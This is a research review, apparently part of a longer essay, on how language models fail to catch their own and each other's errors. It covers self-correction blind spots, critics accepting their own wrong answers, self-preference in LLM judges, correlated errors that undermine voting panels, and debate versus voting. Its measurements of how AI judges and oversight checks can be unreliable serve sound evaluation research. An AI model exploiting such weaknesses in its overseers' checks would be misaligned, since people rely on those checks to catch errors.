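| Cause | Test | Possible remedy |
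|---|---|---|
| The model has learned that Sydney is the capital | It still answers Sydney in a new session | Correct information from outside, or a model without this error |
| The earlier answer or reasoning sways the review | It answers Canberra in a new session | A review that leaves out the earlier text |
| The model treats its own text differently from other people's | It objects when a user's message contains the same text | Presenting the answer as someone else's, or training the model to correct itself |

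A model can accept a mistake for more than one reason at once. For example, if it has only a weak preference for Canberra as Australia's capital, an earlier "Sydney" in its output may easily sway it.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own text. In one condition, the error was in a user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted the same error into the model's own turn and let the model continue. For example, when a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer is 3, the model replied that it is 2. When the 3 was in the model's own turn, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

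The main experiment tested 14 open-weights models that don't reason at length before answering. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with errors from real model solutions. The table shows how often, on average, the models went on to reach the correct answer.

| Questions | Error in a user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
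|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a "blind spot" and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Self-Correction Bench tests whether models correct an error in their own turn as often as they correct the same error in a user's message. The blind spot rate is 0 percent if the position makes no difference and 100 percent if the model never corrects errors in its own turn. The average across the models tested was 64.5 percent.

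If a model corrects an error for a user but leaves the same error in its own turn, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The effect of "Wait" supports this. The word contains no information about the question, but adding it after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. But every solution in the benchmark is wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

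The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model that has just given an answer can stop. Tsui therefore attributes the gap to the text's role in the conversation rather than to authorship. The experiment also measures whether models correct errors without being asked, which is different from self-critique.

Changing the role helped much less with errors that models had made themselves. Tsui showed three small models their own wrong answers in a user's message, and they reached the correct answer in only 4 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the model and the data. When they succeeded, the models had evidently not used all their knowledge the first time, although some successes may have been lucky second attempts. The other errors could come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that the models didn't use in either role. The 64.5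 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how many everyday errors a model could correct.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. In five common training sets for ordinary models, the median example had none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning models' output, the median example had 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent when the error was in a user's message.

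Tsui also altered the model's hidden states. The average difference between the hidden states in the two conditions gives a direction that represents the text's role. When Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn, shifting its hidden states towards the user's role raised its GSM8K accuracy from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

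Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sets of questions, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7 percent of errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3 percent with reasoning on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8 percent.

### Errors in unfinished reasoning

An error may have a different effect when the model still has to finish the solution. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the original model continued from there. They repeated the test with openings that a different model had written. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for five of the models.

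| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |

In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered opening gave the overtime multiplier as 1.5, and Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15. It then went back to the problem's figure of 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

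These models could solve nearly all of the problems when their work was unaltered, so most of the failures came from the altered text, not a lack of ability. DeepSeek-R1's results show that a model can learn to recover from such text. But Silver and colleagues note that the inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. In Eliza's case, the error directly contradicts the question.

QwQ recovered far more often from errors in its own opening than from errors in another model's. The opposite would happen if QwQ were simply more likely to accept its own text. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's tendency to check its work depends on a familiar writing style.

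If earlier text misleads the critic, a new session without that text should help, but the evidence for this is weak. In Song's comparison, a new session had no clear advantage over a single review in the same conversation. The reviewer in the new session still saw the finished work, which could also have misled it.

### Critics from other model families

Using a different model as the critic changes more than starting a new session with the same model, because a different model may not have learned the same errors. Lu and colleagues had models review their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Across their nine sets of tasks, verifier gain was smallest for self-review and largest for review across families.

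Models that were better at solving problems didn't benefit more from reviewing their own work. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at reviewing other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-review.

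Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. Among 132 pairs of different models, critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Between families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller verifier gain.

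These results could mean that critics are biased towards familiar reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains from self-review may instead be small because reasoning models have already checked their work while writing it, which leaves less for a separate review to find.

When a model checks its work before answering, the share of its wrong answers that it later accepts as a critic can rise, even if it has no bias. Suppose a model makes 40 errors and can recognise 20 of them on review. If it answers without checking, it later accepts the other 20, or 50 percent of its wrong answers. If it fixes the 20 it can recognise before answering, only the other 20 remain, and it accepts 100 percent of them, although its ability to recognise errors hasn't changed. A critic from another model family might still catch some of those 20.

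Differences in ability may also explain part of the pattern. When a strong model reviews other families' work, many of the generators are weaker, and their errors may be easier to spot. Lu and colleagues averaged over these generators without adjusting for ability. Ability can also affect the similarity score, since two strong models can have similar solutions simply because both are often right.

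### Errors in difficult proofs

Some models' errors are harder to spot, whichever critic reviews them. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level maths problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. They also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, so a critic that missed one mistake could misjudge many steps. The researchers then tested 29 critics, six of which appear here:

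| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.2% |
| o3 | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 98.4% |

The weakest critics, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly every solution. They hadn't written any of the solutions, so they weren't favouring their own work. A critic that can't follow a proof may accept it because it finds nothing to object to.

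Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to be harder to spot in general, which could explain the result without a bias towards its own work. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is easier than solving, because they found that models agreed with the mathematicians' marks on a larger share of steps than the models got right as generators. But a critic that accepts every step would match the generator's score without checking anything.

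Taking the majority of a critic's repeated verdicts on each step was no better than using a single verdict, even with 16 verdicts. The researchers tested this with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weights OpenAI model, at its lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, a single review raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a scale that combines the two rates in the table. Most of the critic's mistakes at the low setting were apparently systematic, so repeating the review didn't remove them.

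### A model's own errors and other models' errors

To test whether a model favours its own errors, researchers have to account for how lenient the critic is and how convincing each generator's errors are. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open-weights models and five sets of questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. This alone doesn't show a bias, because a critic that approves almost everything would do the same.

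They therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six models. The critics used the same prompt in new sessions and didn't know which model had written each answer. A made-up example with two models shows how this separates the effects. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each critic accepts.

| Critic | Model A's wrong answers | Model B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% |
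| Model B | 50% | 60% |

The odds of acceptance are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. For A's errors, the odds are 4 with critic A and 1 with critic B, so they are four times as high with A. For B's errors, the odds are 1.5 with both critics. Each critic is therefore relatively more accepting of its own errors. Greater leniency in A wouldn't explain this, because it would raise A's odds by the same factor for both models' errors. More convincing errors from A wouldn't explain it either, because they would raise the odds with both critics. If the effect is equally strong for both models, a critic's odds of accepting an error double (√4 = 2) when the error is its own.

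Jin and colleagues used a statistical model to make the same kind of adjustment for all six. After adjustment, the odds that a critic accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A critic that accepts 60 percent of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

The critics worked in new sessions with the source hidden, so neither the earlier conversation nor an author's name can explain this effect. A likely explanation is that the model makes the same mistake again. When Jin and colleagues had the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. Some calls in the study used a temperature of zero. If these calls did too, answers sampled at a higher temperature might repeat the error less often.

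Solving the question again was also a poor way to check the answer. On all five sets of questions, accepting an answer when the new solution agreed with it let through more wrong answers than asking the critic directly. A second solution helps only when it doesn't repeat the first one's error.

The critics also seemed to rely too little on the details of the images. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same data set and asked the critics to judge the answers again. Of the answers they had accepted before, the critics still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong ones and 70.4 percent of the correct ones.

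A more specific check worked better, even with the same model. Suppose the first answer says that a mass is in the left lung. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again without seeing that answer. If the second answer is the right lung, the model writes a neutral question that distinguishes the two answers, such as which side the mass is on. In a new session, it answers only that question from the image. It then selects whichever of the two earlier answers this observation supports.

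MirageCheck reduced false acceptance to 39.5 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the best competing method. Some of the false acceptances therefore came from how the model checked its answers rather than from limits on what it could see. But MirageCheck's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was only 61.2 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

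Using MirageCheck to guide revisions kept average accuracy from falling but hardly raised it. Over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent with an ordinary critic, but ended at 41.3 percent with MirageCheck.

These experiments used small models, and medical images may be an unusually hard case. In a smaller comparison by the same researchers, models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than ones about everyday images.

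### Self-preference and better answers

Models also rate or compare answers as judges, and they may favour their own. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite two studies from 2024, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues, as evidence of this "self-preference". But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Suppose a judge's own answers are correct 80 percent of the time and another model's are correct 60 percent of the time, independently. Only the judge's answer is correct in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of pairs, and only the other model's is correct in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent. When exactly one answer is correct, a judge that always picked the correct answer would choose its own 32/44, or 73 percent, of the time, so only a higher rate would suggest bias.

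Comparing answers of equal quality avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues compared only wrong answers, so their result can't be due to the models' own answers being correct more often. But a model that favoured everything it wrote would also accept more of its own errors, and Jin and colleagues treat this self-preference as a competing explanation.

*Hard2Verify* allows a similar comparison for correct work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often than the other models', though its rates varied less from model to model. These differences could reflect self-preference, but a model may also be better at following its own steps because they use familiar methods.

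A judge might instead favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. When Lu and colleagues measured similarity by the probability a critic assigned to a solution, they again found that critics accepted more wrong answers when similarity was higher. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, but using a critic that assigns high probability to different solutions might.

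### Agreement between the two roles

If models tend to accept their own mistakes, agreement between a model's answers and its later judgments doesn't necessarily show that the answers are correct. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's study, the models with higher agreement made more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

The agreement scores came from 12 kinds of test and were adjusted for chance. The comparison covered 440 combinations of model and medical concept and accounted for the models' accuracy on a medical test. A score 0.3 higher, where 1 is perfect agreement, went with an estimated 1.4 times the odds of a mistake.

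This association doesn't show that agreement causes mistakes. It comes from comparing only ten models, which also differ in their training and in many other ways. The association was also much weaker without one test, in which a model writes an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it.

A tendency to say yes could also affect the scores. In most of the tests, the model agrees with itself by confirming that its output has the requested property, such as being a valid example of a concept. A model that approves everything would therefore score highly without checking anything. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

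The study also doesn't measure whether models miss medical mistakes when they review their own work, because it counts the mistakes they generate, not the ones they accept as critics. The score doesn't identify which concepts a model is most likely to get wrong, either. Within a single model, concepts with higher agreement didn't have significantly more mistakes (*p* = 0.66).

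## Errors that different models share

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, asking other models can help, but only if they get different questions wrong or at least give different wrong answers. Engineers hoped to catch software errors in a similar way with multi-version programming, in which several people write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority output is used. The argument for this method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

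Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests.

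One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, also failed all 323. Some shared failures occurred because more than one student made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, they tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. People working separately can make the same mistake because some inputs are harder to handle than others. For the same reason, samples from one model look correlated when a tester pools easy and hard questions.

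Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Among the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected. Agents from different developers, writing in different programming languages, made the same error of computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

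Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. But voting couldn't remove the shared error. Of all possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed, and the rest failed 416 tests on average and 419 at most.

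### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choices.

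On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same underlying architecture. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their joint errors than two average models did, whereas a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Two highly accurate models from competing companies may therefore differ less in their errors than a buyer would expect.

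Accurate models may make the same errors because they were trained similarly or because of the questions themselves. They make few errors on easy questions, and the hard ones may have a wrong option that looks right to almost everyone. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the measured rate of shared errors, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as agreeing on a wrong one.

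Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer to a question, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if each were right on a random set of questions and spread its wrong answers evenly. If two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with four options, then by chance both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. A third of those shared misses would be the same wrong answer, so the expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Tempting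 wrong options and differences in difficulty between questions also raise this number, so it doesn't measure only what the two models have in common.

Models tend to give higher marks to models that are similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it marked averaged 0.84 across the judges. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models earn higher scores and also resemble strong judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51 percent against 41 percent.

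A judge model will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

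Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning, with three recent language models that reason before judging, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. The language models repeated Jev's most confident errors in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the judges' errors were independent. Passing the cases Jev was least certain about to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human labels to choose the cut-off for passing cases on. However, most of these judges rated texts lower than people did, so some of the shared errors may come from a stricter standard.

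Some ways of calculating error correlation exaggerate how much models share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and reported an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, it makes their errors correlate even when their forecasts are unrelated. If two people picked unrelated probabilities between 40 and 60 percent for events that happen half the time, their errors would still correlate at about 0.99.

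### The effective number of votes

Correlation can be converted into the number of independent judges that would be as informative as a given panel. Suppose a panel has *k* judges, each judge's errors have a variance of *v*, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The share of judges who are wrong on a random question is an average of *k* correlated quantities. Its variance comes from *k* variances of *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rv*, all divided by *k*²:

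variance = (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This equals *k* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. As *k* grows, it approaches 1/*r*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, each model decides whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of equally correlated models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

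Kohli also ran the panel on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI has the same task. In AlphaNLI, the judges choose which of two hypotheses fits a situation, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two replies. The last column gives an estimate of how accurate a vote would have been if the judges had erred independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
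|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. It beat its average member by 4.5 points on MNLI, which is useful to someone who has no marked answers and so can't tell which judge is best. Giving more accurate judges more weight added only 0.2 points on MNLI. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

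The estimates for independent voting are probably too high. Kohli sorted questions into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, and gave each simulated judge one error rate per level. Any other difference in difficulty therefore counts towards the shortfall, including difficulty that no choice of judges could remove.

Another problem is that these tests treat the majority human label as the truth, even when many people chose a different one. A hundred people labelled each item in the first three tests, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. If 45 people answer "neutral", 40 answer "contradiction" and 15 answer "entailment", nine judges that all answer "contradiction" count as making nine identical errors, although 40 people agreed with them. All nine judges differed from the majority on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and about half of their wrong answers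 on these items were "contradiction". The models may use that word more broadly than people do.

Ambiguous labels can't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench has fixed labels instead of a human majority, and the panel was worth even less there.

### Why the formula doesn't give a vote's accuracy

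The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong judges varies, not how often most judges are wrong. Two made-up panels of nine equally accurate judges show the difference. Panel A has the same accuracies as the earlier example with easy and hard questions. Every question has two possible answers, and the judges err independently on any given question.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
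| Each judge's accuracy | 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 70% on four fifths of the questions, 20% on the rest |
| Average accuracy of one judge | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between judges | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Effective number of votes | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Accuracy of a vote of nine | 62% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a very large vote | 50% | 80% |

Panel A has many questions on which most judges are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Panel B's errors are concentrated in a few questions that a single judge would usually get wrong, so voting can reduce accuracy less on them. The formula gives the same result for both panels because it uses only the correlation between pairs of judges. It also doesn't account for whether the judges who are wrong choose the same wrong answer, which matters when there are more than two options.

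### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The most common answer among the 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored above 84.3 percent. When several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

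The vote scored nearly 10 points above the average model's 74.6 percent but lost to the best models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, which is only part of the explanation. The two weakest models, with scores below 60 percent, also counted as much as Gemini in the vote. But weak models alone wouldn't have caused this result. If the 15 models had the same accuracies but erred independently on every question, a vote would have been right about 99 percent of the time.

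At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 people who know no law and guess at random would do just as well. Each has a 75 percent chance of missing a question with four options, so the chance that at least one of them gets it right is

1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7 percent.

All 15 models were right on 31 percent of the questions, so they weren't guessing at random on most of the test. But on 22 of the hardest questions, only one to three models were right, and an isolated correct answer there may be luck. For example, a single model picked the right option on a question about an official resolution whose text the prompt didn't include. No method of combining answers could reliably identify that answer as correct. How much a perfect method could gain over Gemini's 90.5 percent is therefore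 unknown, but probably less than the 7.9 points the figures suggest.

### Why a second model can still help

These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama3.1-70B shared only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, because the percentages measure different things. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. A second model gets 30 of those questions wrong, and on 18 of the 30 it gives the first model's wrong answer. The models then agree on 60 percent of the questions that both get wrong, as on HELM. If the second model gives that answer in every sample on only 9 of the 18, it shares 9 percent of the first model's self-consistent errors.

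Tan and colleagues' test also favoured a low overlap. Their second model was much larger than the first, so it probably knew facts that the first didn't. The answers were free text, which allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question with three wrong options.

A critic can still catch many errors when its own errors are highly correlated with the generator's. In Kohli's main test, the judges were wrong 32.5 percent of the time on average, but with a correlation of 0.391, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59 percent of the time. The second judge is still right on the other 41 percent of the first one's errors. A lone correct judge on a panel of nine would be outvoted, but as the critic of a single answer it can reject that answer by itself, although it will also reject some correct ones. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that critics from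 other model families help more than self-review. Those critics' errors can be correlated with the generator's, as long as they are less similar to them than the generator's own judgments are.

Someone choosing a second model should count how often it is right on the questions the first model gets wrong. Neither the developer's name nor the second model's overall accuracy is a substitute for this count.

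### Debate compared with voting

In a debate, a model that has the right answer might change the other models' answers instead of being outvoted. After one or more rounds, a program usually takes a vote. Huang and colleagues found that voting on independent answers beat debate between copies of GPT-3.5, but they tested only one benchmark.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, with five copies of the same model. They tried three debate designs, which differ in who reads whose answers. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks, using the best debate design in each case.

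| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 71.6% | 67.6% |

Debate did worse than the vote, even though two rounds require about three times as many responses. Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each copy holds a belief about every possible answer and strengthens its belief in the answers it sees. The process resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn has three white balls for the correct answer and two black ones for a wrong answer. Someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of white balls rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 or falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so on average it stays at 0.6. Debate can likewise move a group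 towards or away from the correct answer, but the expected belief in that answer doesn't change.

In this model, the copies respond only to how many others gave each answer, so it leaves out the main reason to hold a debate: a sound argument might persuade more often than a faulty one. The experiments are better evidence that sound arguments rarely had this advantage, because the average accuracy of the individual copies hardly changed from round to round. A vote after the debate can then be less accurate than a vote before it, because copies that have read one another's answers no longer make mistakes independently.

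Debate beat voting on some benchmarks. On questions about professional medicine, Qwen's best debate scored 81.6 percent and the vote 79.4 percent. When the copies were told to play different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2 percent and the vote 82.4 percent. These comparisons favour debate because they set the best of nine combinations of design and length against a single vote. Choi and colleagues also had copies adopt the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 76.3 percent, slightly below the plain vote.

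Copies of one model have little new information to give each other, so debate might work better between different models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a study of open-weights models, reports only a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate opinion questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but in more than 90 percent of comparisons a model's final choice matched its initial one. If that also held for questions with correct answers, a vote after a debate would rarely differ from a vote before it. It may not hold in mathematics, where one model can point to another's faulty step.

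Qian also summarises earlier comparisons with equal computing budgets, in which debate did better at some budgets and voting at others. The clearest advantage for debate comes from a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which two models argued in front of a judge. Debate gave better results than asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, where the debaters had no extra information, the results were mixed.

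## Checks that bring in outside information

A calculator, a search engine or a person can bring in information that a model lacks, as the article did in Kenton and colleagues' debates. Such a check is independent of the model's mistake if its result depends on the world or on fixed rules rather than on the beliefs that produced the answer.

Most checks are only partly independent of the model. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) divides a tool-based check into three steps. The model writes a request, the tool carries it out, and the model reads a verdict from the result. The model's beliefs can affect the first and last steps. If a model thinks that Janet sells the seven eggs she uses, it will ask a calculator for 7 × 2, and the result will match its wrong answer of $14.

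| Check | Systematic error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Wrong arithmetic | Calculating the wrong quantity |
| Running code on tests | A false belief about what the code does | A misreading of the task that the tests share |
| Retrieved documents | A false or outdated fact | A misconception that the documents repeat |
| Proof checker | An invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim |
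| Human label | A mistake the person can recognise | A mistake the person shares or overlooks |

Arithmetic is the simplest case. Kang and colleagues asked small Llama models to check calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1B model became much less accurate as the calculations got longer, while the 3B model stayed reliable. Letting the 1B model write and run code removed most of the drop in accuracy.

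### Critique with and without tools

In an early comparison, Gou, Shao and colleagues (*CRITIC*, 2023) ran the same critique loop with and without Google search. The model answered a question, wrote search queries to check its answer, read up to 400 characters from the top page, and then revised the answer. Without search, the model made up the evidence itself. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5's answers that exactly matched the reference, with 500 questions per set.

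| Questions | First answer | Critique without search | Critique with search | Vote over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 52.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 35.8 |

Critique scored 1.6 to 7.2 points higher with search than without it. Running code helped less. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems, critique raised its accuracy from 72.5 to 77.0 percent without the results of running them and to 78.2 percent with them. A likely reason is that a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong quantity.

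The measured benefit of a tool also depends on the prompt it is compared with. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave GPT-4o pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63 percent of the time. A system that split the answers into claims and searched the web for each one was right 81 percent of the time. But GPT-4o reached 78 percent without tools when a more detailed prompt told it to write its own answer first, and adding search raised that only to 80 percent.

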